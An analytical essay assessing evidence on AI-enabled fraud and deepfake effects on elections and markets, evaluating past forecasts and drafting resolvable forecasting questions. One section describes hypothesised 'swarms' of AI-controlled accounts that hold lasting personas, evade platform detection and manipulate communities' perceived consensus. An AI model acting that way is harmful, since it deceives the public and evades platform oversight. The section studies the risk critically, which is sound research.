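Total losses have so far stayed close to the path of 32% annual growth. They would have to grow by 38% a year to reach $40 billion in 2027, and would reach about $33 billion if they kept growing at the 2025 rate. Reaching $40 billion would not confirm that AI was responsible, because losses grew faster than 32% a year before generative AI was common.

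A narrower forecast is easier to test. Deloitte estimated that losses from generative AI email fraud could total about $11.5 billion by 2027 if criminals adopted the technology aggressively. All business email compromise, with or without AI, cost $3.0 billion in 2025. If Deloitte meant an annual figure, total losses from business email compromise would have to nearly quadruple in two years to reach it, even if AI were involved in every case.

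### Evidence that AI had raised total losses

The amount that criminals steal with AI overstates what AI adds, because some of those thefts replace older methods:

increase due to AI = losses from frauds that used AI − losses the same criminals would have caused without it

If criminals would have stolen 80% of the $893 million even without AI, AI added about $180 million, less than 1% of all reported losses. If the FBI also counted only a tenth of AI fraud, AI added $1.8 billion, or about 9%.

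National totals vary too much to show whether AI has increased losses. Reported losses grew by 21%, 33% and 26% in the last three years, a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. With the usual multiplier of 2.8, AI would have had to add about 16 points of growth in one year, or $2.7 billion, to be detectable. That is three times the AI-related losses the FBI counted. Even this threshold is unreliable because it is based on only three years of data.

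To measure AI's share of fraud consistently, specialists could examine the recordings and messages from a random sample of cases each year, using the same criteria. An annual survey could ask a random sample of the public about losses they had not reported. If losses from AI fraud rose and losses from other fraud fell by the same amount, criminals would probably just be switching to AI.

To show that AI had caused an increase, researchers would also need a comparison group. Voice-cloning software becomes convincing in some languages before others, so speakers of the later languages could serve as that group. If losses to telephone impersonation jumped in one language after good software arrived, and then in the next language when it arrived there, general growth in fraud would be an unlikely explanation. The researchers would have to check that other frauds against the same people had not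 fallen, since scammers who switch from fake invoices to cloned voices shift losses from one category to another.

Police could provide more direct evidence from the records of the large scam centres they raid. If a centre's takings per worker doubled after it adopted AI, and its workforce did not shrink, its victims' total losses rose. Comparing its takings with those of similar centres that had not adopted AI would show how much of the increase was due to AI.

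## Why large effects have not been found, and what may have been missed

Victims reported $893 million in AI-related fraud losses to the FBI in 2025, but no one has shown that an AI fake changed the result of a national election or moved a major share index for more than a few minutes. Researchers and commentators have offered at least six explanations for the lack of large effects on elections. These can all be true at once, because most concern different steps in the exposure chain: how many voters a fake reaches, how many of those believe it, and how many believers change their vote.

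### Six explanations

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that distribution is the bottleneck. AI makes fakes cheaper to produce but not to distribute. If they are right, more fakes should change little, and effects should grow when someone with a large audience or budget spreads one. The Pentagon picture fits this well, since share prices began to fall in the same minute that an account with 650,000 followers posted the story.

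Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, put more weight on demand. Conspiracy theories, for example, are about equally available online everywhere but more popular in more corrupt countries. People who want misinformation can already find more than they can read, so extra supply mostly competes for the same attention. A small group of very active users consumes most misinformation. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a successful falsehood mostly reaches people who already agree with its message, so it can change few votes.

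Simon, Altay and Mercier also cite an estimate that the appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as the appeal of reliable content to shift the overall balance toward misinformation. Ratios of that size follow if misinformation makes up 1% to 5% of what people consume. At 1%, reliable content has 99 times the audience, so a 1% gain in its appeal offsets a 99% gain for misinformation. But this argument is about averages, and demand for a particular piece of news can appear suddenly. In April 2025, traders badly wanted to hear about tariff relief, and a single false headline sent prices up.

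Cheapfakes may also deceive people as well as deepfakes do. Kapoor and Narayanan report that cheapfakes were seven times as common as AI items in the News Literacy Project's US data and over 20 times as common in Bangladesh. They note that Donald Trump's supporters could have made pictures of Taylor Swift fans in "Swifties for Trump" shirts without AI, by handing out free shirts at a rally. Such substitutes would explain why AI adds little, but not why fakes of every kind seem to have small effects. Cheapfakes also can't always replace deepfakes. The Arup employee doubted a written message but then believed a video call with several faked colleagues, which the fraudsters could not have staged with old footage.

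The broadest explanation is that political campaigns rarely persuade anyone. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews the evidence. One analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections, and nine further experiments gave the same average. An eight-month advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters changed turnout only slightly. When researchers removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, they found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. That experiment is weaker evidence about a fake aimed at one candidate, because it removed both parties' ads, whose effects could have cancelled out. The difficulty of persuading voters should also offer less protection against a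 fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn, which can lose her votes without changing anyone's opinion of her.

Quick corrections may also help explain why large effects have not been found. In Governing's *Concerns About AI Election Impacts Are Overblown (So Far)*, Chris McIsaac of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, describes how officials in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, in October 2024 exposed a fake video of an election worker destroying ballots. He notes that rival candidates have an incentive to correct lies about themselves, whereas election offices have no natural defenders and must correct lies on their own.

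But according to Simon and Altay, fact-checks reliably reduce false beliefs while barely changing how people feel about candidates or plan to vote. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, suggests this is because seeing a public figure do something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings even if they know the footage is synthetic. If correcting a false belief wins back few votes, fast fact-checkers cannot have saved many, but the false belief may also have changed few votes to begin with.

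Finally, the fakes may not have been good enough. VICE's *Did AI Deepfakes Change the 2024 US Election?* (2024) gives this as the reason they made so little difference that year. If so, effects will grow as the tools improve, and R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* (2026) raised the concern that 2026 could be the year the harm fully arrived. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, likewise warned against mistaking the success of 2024 for stability. Kapoor and Narayanan expected that better tools would not increase the effects, because people who like a message will accept a crude fake.

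| Explanation | What it predicts | Case that fits | Case that strains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution is the bottleneck | Effects grow when someone buys or already has a large audience | Canada, 2025: most deepfakes had small audiences | US midterms, 2026: heavy spending but no known large effect |
| Demand is limited and audiences already agree | Fakes mostly reach the target's opponents | Slovakia, 2023: the clip spread in pro-Fico channels | New Hampshire, 2024: the robocall went to Biden's own party |
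| Cheapfakes do the same work | Effects would be similar without AI | White House hoax, 2013: a text-only tweet moved prices | Arup, 2024: the employee doubted the message but believed the call |
| Campaign persuasion is weak | Even widely seen fakes move few votes | US midterms, 2026: no known large effect despite heavy spending | Elizabeth Warren experiment, 2020: one video lowered her rating by 4.5 points |
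| Corrections arrive quickly | Effects last longest where checking is slow | Tariff pause, 2025: most of the rise had gone seven minutes after CNBC reported the denial | US and Dutch experiment, 2021: fact-checks left some of the damage |
| The fakes were not good enough | Effects grow as fakes improve | Pentagon picture, 2023: visible flaws helped doubters | US midterms, 2026: better tools but no known large effect |

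### Reach and quality in the 2026 midterms

Two of these conditions were different in the 2026 midterms. Video generators had improved greatly since 2024, and sponsors spent the $187 million that Deck reports to put AI ads in front of voters. If poor quality or limited reach had been the only obstacle to large effects, those effects should have appeared in 2026.

No one appears to have published a measurement of the ads' effect, and comparing a state's result with its polls would not detect an effect smaller than about 12 points. The ads can still be compared with the fake recording that, according to one theory, made Michal Šimečka lose Slovakia's election. For that theory to be right, roughly 0.03 views per voter must have shifted the result by about five points. At an illustrative 3 cents a viewing, the American ads reached the average adult about 23 times, more than 700 times as much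 exposure. If fakes were as potent as the Slovak theory requires, the Republican sponsors who bought most of these ads should have gained far more than five points, even with steeply diminishing returns. Democrats would then have won the national House vote by well over 19 points without the ads, instead of about 14, which is hard to believe.

The comparison is limited because many of the 2026 ads were cartoonish or carried AI disclosures, and few resembled a secret recording released two days before a vote. The effect of a convincing fake scandal that reaches a mass audience remains untested.

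The exposure chain suggests why neither change should have been enough. In the original example, a fake reached 10% of voters, convinced 30% of the people it reached and made 5% of the believers switch sides, which moved the margin by 0.3 points.

| Change to the example | Shift in the margin (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| Everyone who sees the fake believes it | 1.0 |
| Every voter sees the fake | 3.0 |
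| Every voter sees it and believes it | 10.0 |
| Every voter sees it and believes it, but only 0.5% of believers switch | 1.0 |

Weak persuasion is the most important of the six explanations because it would keep effects small even if the limits on reach and quality disappeared. It also has the best evidence from outside the deepfake cases. Perfect quality would at most roughly triple the effect, because belief cannot rise above 100%. Greater reach could increase it more, but the result would still depend on how many believers switch.

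### Missing data and small races

Not everyone accepts that the effects were small. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) think dismissing AI's influence is as rash as predicting catastrophe was, and they quote the title of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay as an example of such dismissal. Their team at New York University spent months building an archive of AI in political communication and found only 71 examples.

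The number is low largely because of how the team had to search. Meta and Google label political ads that use AI, but the data that researchers can download doesn't include the label. So assistants went through the companies' ad libraries by hand, looking for a small grey line that read "digitally created". The team had also asked political consultants for material and received very little, perhaps because voters dislike AI. A group at Purdue University that included posts by ordinary users found just under 500 items going back to 2017. Brennen and colleagues want a yes-or-no field for AI in the ad data, which would help a great deal with finding ads but not private messages or ordinary posts.

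An enormous effect would probably show up in election results even if Meta shared no data, but an effect of a percentage point or less might not.

Effects may also be concentrated in local contests, which get less scrutiny. Brennen and colleagues set out to cover these races and found AI in county and state campaigns, but no evidence that it changed votes. A rough calculation shows how such effects could go unnoticed. Suppose fakes reduce their targets' margins by 0.3 points in each of 1,000 contested local races, and that without the fakes the results would have been spread evenly from a 30-point win to a 30-point loss for the target. The fakes would change the winner only where the target would otherwise have won by less than 0.3 points. That is 0.5% of the races, or five, and all five would look like ordinary close results.

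Nobody knows whether the number of fakes about local officials is closer to ten or ten thousand. Forgers have less to gain from targeting local offices, and a fake about a county commissioner is unlikely to spread far on its own.

### Coordinated AI accounts

A newer argument is that AI could remove the distribution limit. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied language, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. This variety could help them evade platforms, which catch older bot networks because the accounts behave too much alike. A swarm's accounts could join an online community, learn its slang, win followers over months and then make a fringe claim look like the general opinion. Since people tend to adopt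 what their peers seem to think, the operators could influence them without a convincing fake.

Researchers found that Russia's human-run Twitter campaign in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that just 1% of users saw 70% of its content. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite this campaign for comparison and argue that AI could overcome the costs and slow pace that limited such operations.

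Wider distribution alone would not have made that campaign powerful. If the same volume of content had reached all users equally, those outside the 1% would have seen only about 3.3 times as much. To have a large effect, a swarm would also have to post far more or persuade far better. Better persuasion is conceivable, since Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which language models shifted deep-seated beliefs. But people in those studies had agreed to take part, whereas a swarm has to compete for attention with everything else in the feed.

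Schroeder, Cha and colleagues present the harms to democracy as conditional, and they expect platforms to intervene if fake accounts start to drive real users away. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier considered a similar idea, that chatbots might befriend many people and then feed them falsehoods. They set it aside as speculative. It is less speculative now that AI agents can work unsupervised for long periods, but no one appears to have measured a swarm's effect on a vote. Most swarm accounts would also not meet the definition of impersonation, because they would pose as invented citizens rather than particular people.

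The reassuring evidence may not apply everywhere. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and Kapoor and Narayanan think their argument about demand fits best where the main parties are equally able to reach voters. A government that controls the main broadcasters could spread a fake widely and keep the correction off the air. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) discusses the risks for democracy and development in Africa.

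### Candidates, trust and dismissed evidence

Comparing votes would not reveal some harms, such as people deciding not to stand for office because of abuse. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that thousands of AI accounts could harass a politician or journalist with tailored abuse, and that the target might leave public life before anyone realised the critics were not real. Sexual deepfakes could have the same result, and Simon, Altay and Mercier note that such images harm women disproportionately.

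The concern that deepfakes deter officeholders from standing again is reasonable, but there is very little data on it. Researchers could test it by following officeholders who were targeted and similar ones who were not, and comparing how many stand again. If 70% normally do, detecting a fall to 60% would take about 350 people in each group. Finding 350 targets would be difficult, especially since some would prefer not to draw attention to the fakes.

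Fakes could also erode trust in general. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that people who consume more artificial media may become less able to tell true from false and may also care less. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Axios that constant vigilance is tiring and can lead people to assume that everything is fake until proven otherwise. FiftyPlusOne describes an experiment that supports part of this, in which AI disclaimers on a mix of real and fake videos made voters more distrustful of the content. Suspicion may already be widespread. Motyl and Gurley's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* cites a survey in which 47% of US voters said they sometimes saw what they thought was AI-generated election content.

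In McIsaac's figures, by contrast, the share of US voters who thought the election was run well rose from 59% in 2020 to 88% in 2024, which was supposed to be the year of the deepfake. As he acknowledges, the increase came largely from Republicans who supported Trump, so the figures mostly measure the effect of his win. A rise of 29 points would have hidden any three-point loss of confidence caused by AI. Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment did find a loss of trust in news on social media, but a tiny one. Simon and Altay suggest that alarming claims about AI could themselves reduce trust in democracy, and a survey could not easily separate that effect from the effect of the fakes.

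The liar's dividend is even harder to count, because the content being called fake is real. The Atlantic Council (2024) describes a viral claim that photographs of a crowd at a Kamala Harris event were AI-generated, on the grounds that the side of her plane did not reflect the crowd. The plane was angled away from the crowd, thousands of people attended, and journalists took their own pictures. An inventory of deepfakes would omit this episode, even though the deception relied on the existence of deepfakes.

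Experiments have found that politicians' denials of real evidence as fake can work, though mostly against written reports. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that politicians do not need AI for this. Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape, a recording of him making lewd remarks about women, years before voice cloning became widely available. In their view, a denial's success depends on whether the audience already trusts the person making it.

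The Harris photographs were hard to dismiss as AI fakes because there were so many witnesses. A politician caught on a leaked recording of a private conversation has a better chance of being believed when blaming AI, since only the participants know what was said. Researchers could measure the liar's dividend outside the laboratory by collecting authenticated recordings of this kind and comparing how much support was lost by politicians who blamed AI and by those who did not.

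### Why prices recover

False reports have moved markets, by as much as 5.5% in the tariff case, but the effects have disappeared quickly. This is partly because the claims concerned public matters, which officials could check and deny within half an hour.

The other part is that traders can make money by correcting the price. In the earlier Pentagon example, the index fell by 0.3% because the market put a 10% probability on an explosion that would lower it by 3%. A trader who puts the probability at 2% can buy at the reduced price. She gains 0.3% if the report is false and loses a further 2.7% if it is true:

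expected gain = 0.98 × 0.3% − 0.02 × 2.7% = 0.24%

That is $240,000 on $100 million, before trading costs. Her purchase also pushes the price back up, and she can buy without waiting for a denial or convincing anybody else. This probably helps explain how the S&P 500 recovered from the report of an explosion at the Pentagon 16 minutes before the fire department denied it.

In a market, a few well-funded sceptics can outweigh thousands of people who believe a fake, because influence over the price depends on how much money each side trades. Elections have no equivalent, since a sceptical voter has only one vote and cannot use it to undo someone else's mistake. A rival campaign benefits from exposing a fake, but it has to reach the believers and change their minds before they vote.

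The correction can also fail in markets. If other traders treat a rising price as evidence that the news is true, as they did during the tariff rally, the price may climb further before it falls, which makes betting against it dangerous. A trader who borrowed to make the bet may have to close it at a loss before the truth comes out.

Waiting for an overpriced share to fall is also expensive. To bet against it, a trader borrows the share for a fee, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. In the six months after the paid articles that Kogan and colleagues studied, the smallest companies' shares rose by an average of 8%. If the borrowing fee were, say, 16% a year, waiting six months for the price to fall back would cost about as much as the trader stood to gain.

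## How earlier predictions turned out

An explanation for the lack of large effects is more convincing if someone gave it before the event. Researchers, officials and forecasters have made predictions about political deepfakes since 2018, but few stated them in a way that could later be judged right or wrong.

### The cocktail wager of 2018

In June 2018, a group of researchers bet drinks on whether a deepfake would disrupt an election campaign. The "yes" side would win if, by the end of 2018, a deepfake video about a political candidate got more than two million views before anyone debunked it, according to the IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in Climateer Investing's *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018). Political Wire's *Will Deepfakes Disrupt the Midterm Elections* (2018) quotes WIRED's report that Rebecca Crootof, a law researcher at Yale, bet on "yes" and that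 the campaign could be anywhere in the world.

Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT, noted that software could already simulate Obama's voice or a video of Trump, and he thought people would obviously have a financial interest in using it. But in that case, he asked, "why haven't we seen it yet?"

Undark's *How Worried Should We Be About Deepfakes* (December 2018) argued that propagandists want to spread as much disinformation as they can with the fewest resources. Deepfakes then took a lot of data, computing power and expertise, and a mislabelled photograph worked nearly as well. The article also predicted that detection tools would improve alongside the fakes and that press coverage of deepfakes would make the public more wary.

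The "no" side of the bet appears to have won. Hwang wrote in mid-December that deepfakes had played no part in the US midterms. The forecasting site Metaculus ran a narrower version, limited to national US candidates, and resolved it as "no". Neither source covers campaigns in other countries, but journalists looked for such a video all year and would probably have noticed one with two million views.

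The researchers could settle the bet because it had a deadline and because a video, its view count and its debunking all leave public records. The terms also excluded near misses such as Jordan Peele's fake Obama video, which drew millions of views that spring but revealed that it was fake and did not show a candidate. They still left room for argument over, for example, whether to add together the views of separate copies, and a fake that nobody exposed could not have counted.

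The bet was about reach, though, so a "yes" would have been little evidence of an effect on votes. Even if every viewer was a different American voter, two million viewers would have been about 1.7% of the roughly 120 million people who voted in the 2018 midterms. At the belief and switching rates in the earlier worked example, a fake with that reach would move the national margin by 0.05 points.

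Hwang also bet that deepfakes would make no significant appearance in the 2020 elections, and NPR's reporting on that year's presidential race supports him. His argument about cost no longer holds, because the fake Biden recording of 2024 cost only $150. Hwang had expected costs to fall and still thought deepfakes might never pose a significant threat, but that prediction can't be scored because it is hedged and has no end date.

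### Scoring a probability

Metaculus' *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate* attracted 81 forecasters, whose combined probability was 20%. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, shows how good that forecast was:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The Metaculus forecast of 20% scored (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04, and would have scored (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 if the video had appeared. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

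Exaggeration doesn't pay under this rule. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *f*, her expected score is:

*q*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *q*)*f*² = (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

A forecaster gets her best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by stating the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 20% chance, she can expect a score of 0.16 if she says 20%, 0.20 if she says 0%, and 0.25 if she says 50%. On a single question, exaggerating may still earn a better score. Someone who had called the 2018 video impossible would have scored a perfect 0, which does not prove that 20% was too high. Separating skill from luck requires an average over many questions.

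A forecast's score also depends on when the analyst takes the forecast. Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) asked whether, before 2025, a politician in a G20 country would blame a deepfake for losing a major election. It opened in May 2023 and resolved as "no". The last combined forecast of its 187 participants was 1%, which gives an almost perfect Brier score, but by then the event had hardly any time left to happen.

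Metaculus also calculates a "baseline" score over a question's whole life. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0, and certainty in the right answer scores 100. This question's combined forecast scored −51.7, the same as a constant forecast of about 65% would have, so the forecasters must have thought such a claim likely for much of the period.

A third question, Metaculus' *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023), was about networks of fake accounts that aimed to influence the 2024 US presidential election. Its 64 forecasters put the probability at 66%. The question closed at the end of 2024 and was still unresolved in January 2025.

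| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of a national US candidate gets over 2 million views, 2018 | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| Politician blames a deepfake for losing a major G20 election, last forecast | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Same question, constant forecast with the same baseline score | 65% | No | 0.42 |
| Meta reports AI-driven fake accounts aimed at the 2024 US election | 66% | Pending in January 2025 | 0.12 if yes, 0.44 if no |

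None of these questions measures whether a fake changed votes. A losing candidate can blame a deepfake that had no effect, and Meta announces only what it finds and chooses to publish.

Questions that come closer to measuring effects have tended to be vaguer. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, hosted several. In September 2024, traders on its question *Will there be a major deepfake scandal* put the probability of one in the US presidential campaign at 26%. To qualify, a fake had to be intended to influence the election, reach at least 100,000 voters, and still be believed by "many people", a number that was never specified, after it had been conclusively debunked.

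In another Manifold market, on whether a party would use fabricated audio against an opponent, traders had to ask for a resolution. One trader leaned toward "no" by default and asked whether anyone knew of a case that might count. Another mentioned the New Hampshire robocall, but it was not clearly the work of an opponent and did not fabricate dirt on Biden.

The question with the highest probability also had the loosest criteria. Manifold's *Will AI have a significant impact on a national (general) election* covers OECD countries, which are mostly rich economies, until 2028, and traders have put it at 82%. A "noticeable change" in voters' perceptions is enough for a "yes" if it is attributable to AI, and targeted advertising counts as well as deepfakes. A trader could therefore give this question 82% while putting the chance that a deepfake decides a national election at 1%.

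### Warnings of an "AI election"

Most public warnings before 2024 did not include a probability. Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy* (2023) reports that Nancy Gibbs, director of Harvard's Shorenstein Center, predicted history would look back on 2024 as the first AI election. She was right if she meant that campaigns, pranksters and propagandists would use generative AI and that it would be widely discussed, but there is no evidence for her prediction if she meant that AI would decide who won.

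Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared AI deepfakes of politicians to an atomic bomb that could "change the course of voter preferences", according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. Simon and Altay collect other predictions, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". They also cite a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information. The 86% is the share of researchers who were concerned, and a person can be extremely concerned about something she thinks has a 5% chance of happening.

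The inventories of 2024 found far fewer fakes than such language implied. The Munich Security Conference judged that, through September 2024, AI had been less common and less effective in disinformation campaigns than widely expected. That is evidence against the atomic bomb comparison, but some warnings were compatible with almost any result. IVN's *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election* argued that moving relatively few votes in swing districts could change the outcome. This is true, but no poll could detect a shift that small, so an election with no visible effect from AI could not prove the warning wrong.

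### The World Economic Forum's rankings

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation first among global risks over the next two years, and journalists and researchers often cite this ranking as evidence of expert alarm. It was based on a September 2023 survey of more than 1,400 experts, policymakers and business leaders. The World Economic Forum attributed the concern largely to AI's potential to flood the world's information systems with false narratives. According to ASIS International's *In a Vital Election Year, Disinformation Woes Top the Chart*, the report said that misinformation "may undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments" and that violent protests or even terrorism could follow.

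Misinformation ranked first again in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025). Zurich North America's *Global Risk Report spells out top risks for 2025 and beyond* (2025) dates the report's survey to September and October 2024, before the US vote but after the British, Indian and European Parliament elections. Misinformation stayed first even though those earlier elections had passed without an obvious AI disaster. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), it fell to second, behind "geoeconomic confrontation", which covers measures such as sanctions and tariffs.

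For its two-year ranking, the Forum asks respondents to rate the likely impact of each of 33 risks from 1 (low severity) to 7 (high severity), then takes a simple average. In the latest edition, 1,105 people rated at least one risk. Respondents don't state how likely each risk is, so someone might give 7 to a catastrophe she thinks has a 2% chance and 4 to a nuisance she considers certain, and the catastrophe would rank higher. Other respondents may factor in probability because the question says "likely impact", and it is impossible to tell from the average how many did.

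A risk's rank also depends on how the other risks score. Geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places in the 2026 edition, after a year of trade disputes, and that alone could have pushed misinformation into second place even if misinformation's own score had risen.

In a separate survey question that sounds more like a forecast, respondents pick the one risk most likely to cause a material global crisis in the coming year. Misinformation came fourth for 2025 and fifth for 2026, when 7% chose it, or about 90 of the 1,302 respondents reported by the World Economic Forum. The 7% is the share of respondents who ranked misinformation above every other risk, not the probability of a misinformation crisis. Nobody would choose misinformation if everyone gave it a 30% chance of causing a crisis and gave war 31%, while everyone would choose it if they gave it 2% and every other risk 1%.

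The category is also much wider than deepfakes, since it includes false claims made without AI and on subjects other than elections. The survey has a separate item for "adverse outcomes of AI technologies". Simon and Altay mention that the 2024 and 2025 reports listed it as potentially severe, but it ranked only 29th and 31st in their two-year outlooks. The Forum suggests that respondents may see AI's dangers as distant or as part of other risks, such as misinformation.

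The World Economic Forum (2024) predicted that misinformation "will present one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process" within two years. Romania's presidential election was annulled during that period, which was a serious disruption, but the court did not base its ruling on AI impersonation. Whether one such case fulfils the prediction depends on what "biggest ever" means.

### The sceptics' predictions

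The best-known sceptical forecast is *Misinformation reloaded?*, which Simon, Altay and Mercier published in 2023, before the main elections. They conceded that generative AI could increase the supply of misinformation but argued that people would not consume much more of it. Some readers misremember the essay as a prediction that there would be no flood of AI fakes. Simon, Altay and Mercier made separate arguments about quantity, quality and personalisation.

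| Argument | What the sceptics allowed | What they expected | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | AI could increase supply | Limited attention and demand would keep consumption from rising much | Low counts in 2024, far more AI advertising in 2026 |
| Quality | AI might make falsehoods more appealing | Most people would not see them, because they mainly use a few popular news outlets | Modest reach for most fakes, but ads can reach people who never look for them |
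| Personalisation | AI might tailor messages better | Effects would stay small, because targeting and persuasion are hard | No known large effect on an election |

The low counts of 2024 therefore support the essay only indirectly. They fit its claim that AI had "very little room to operate", but its main prediction would still have held if many fakes had appeared and nobody had watched them. Hwang, by contrast, had predicted that deepfakes would hardly appear, and the 2026 midterms would have proved him wrong if he had extended his bet that far.

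Judged by the same standard as the alarmed forecasters, the sceptics did only somewhat better. They gave no probabilities or deadlines, and they expected "at best modest effects" without saying how large a modest effect could be. In 2025, Simon and Altay wrote that the predicted outsized effects had not happened and noted that they had been sceptical beforehand. They deserve credit for that scepticism, but only about large effects.

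Some of their reasons also depended on the technology of 2023. For example, they argued that language models could not tailor messages to individual users very well because the models had no direct information about them. This obstacle is weaker for AI agents that remember the people they talk to. The argument that persuasion is difficult for humans and machines alike does not depend on the state of the technology and has held up better.

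### Warnings before the 2026 midterms

The warnings about 2026 were more cautious, perhaps because those about 2024 had proved inaccurate. Linzer and Harper cautioned against treating the calm of 2024 as a guide, the R Street Institute worried that the full harm might arrive in 2026, and some Republican operatives warned of a backlash against deepfakes.

Linzer and Harper were right that 2024 was a poor guide to how much campaigns would use AI. A forecast extrapolated from that year's spending on AI-generated ads would have missed nearly all of the $187 million spent in 2026. Nobody appears to have measured the ads' effect on votes, so whether the predicted harm or backlash occurred is still unknown.

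The terms of the 2018 wager would have been hard to apply in 2026. Many AI ads probably passed the threshold of two million viewings, which a sponsor could buy for $60,000 at 3 cents each. But the researchers had imagined a secret forgery that would fool people until somebody exposed it. Some of the 2026 ads disclosed their use of AI, and others were so absurd that many viewers didn't need a fact-checker. It is unclear when a fake that is obvious from the start counts as debunked, so both sides could have claimed to win.

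## Making a calibrated forecast

Unlike the 2018 wager, the claim that "deepfakes will swing an election" has no deadline or measurable threshold. It also doesn't specify what counts as swinging an election, what evidence would show it, or who would decide. A probability means little until a forecaster has specified these things.

### Writing a question that can be resolved

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock: could a clairvoyant say definitively whether the event happened? The claim about swinging an election fails this test because even a clairvoyant who saw every vote cast in 2028 would not see how people would have voted without the fake. The forecasting question therefore has to be about something that leaves a public record, such as a published estimate of the effect.

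Metaculus also tells question writers to define their terms, settle edge cases in advance, and name a fallback in case the chosen source stops publishing. It still annuls about 8% of its questions, according to *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026).

A precise question can still miss what the asker wants to know. Gil calls such questions misaligned in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* and describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile. North Korea launched one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which refused, so the market resolved as "no". *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a similar market on debt forgiveness. The government forgave the debt, but the rules counted only forgiveness by law or executive order, and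 many traders lost money.

Loose criteria cause the opposite problem. Metaculus' *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022) asked whether such a deepfake would make the front page of a major news source. Forecasters gave this a 75% chance, and the question resolved as "yes", but front-page coverage reflects what editors find newsworthy and is weak evidence that votes or prices changed.

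It is also risky to make a forecast's resolution depend on an official declaring that a deepfake decided an election. A Metaculus checklist advises against criteria that depend on someone using particular words, because public figures under pressure often choose vague ones.

### A question about elections

*Will researchers establish that a deepfake moved the margin by at least one percentage point in a national or statewide election held in 2027 or 2028?*

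| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Event | One deepfake, or several making the same false claim, changes the vote for a president, a national parliament, a US governor or a US senator |
| Threshold | An estimated change of at least 1 point in the margin between the top two candidates or parties, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero |
| Dates | Election held between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028; study published by 31 December 2030 |
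| Accepted evidence | A peer-reviewed study that compares people or places with different exposure to the fake; a gap between polls and the result is not enough |
| Judge | Three political scientists who have published on campaign effects, named before the question opens; two must find it more likely than not that the fake moved the margin by at least 1 point |
| Edge cases | Cheapfakes do not count; AI attack ads count if they show a real person doing or saying something that did not happen, with or without a label |
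| No qualifying study | Resolves as "no", meaning "not established" |

The forecast allows two extra years for a study to be published because this kind of research is slow. Spenkuch and Toniatti published their advertising study in 2018, six years after the last election it covered. A deadline at the end of 2028 would in practice exclude the US presidential election that November.

The judges are there because a statistical threshold alone would not exclude chance findings. Suppose a fake moves the margin by 0.3 points, and a study measures the effect with a standard error of 0.5 points. About 8% of such studies would report an effect of at least 1 point, more than three times the true effect, and nearly all of those results would be statistically significant. With three studies, the chance of at least one such result would be about 22%.

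A panel adds uncertainty because forecasters must also predict what the judges will think. Naming the judges early reduces this uncertainty, since forecasters can read their work. The panel also makes the question too laborious for some platforms. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, so this one would suit a research institute better.

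### A question about markets

*Will a deepfake cause a fall in the S&P 500 in 2027 or 2028?* The answer depends heavily on how large the fall must be and how long it must last, so the table gives two versions of the question.

| Element | Brief fall | Lasting fall |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | At least 0.3% within 10 minutes | At least 1% within 30 minutes, with no return to the starting level during the next 390 minutes of trading (one full day) |
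| Starting level | Last one-minute price before a news outlet or an account with 100,000 followers first carries the fake | Same |
| Dates | 1 January 2027 to 31 December 2028 | Same |
| Accepted evidence | One-minute index prices, a time-stamped copy of the post and a published forensic analysis finding that AI made or altered the item | Same |
| Judge | Three financial economists, named before the question opens; two must find that the fake was probably the main cause | Same |
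| Edge cases | False reports spread only as text do not count | Same |
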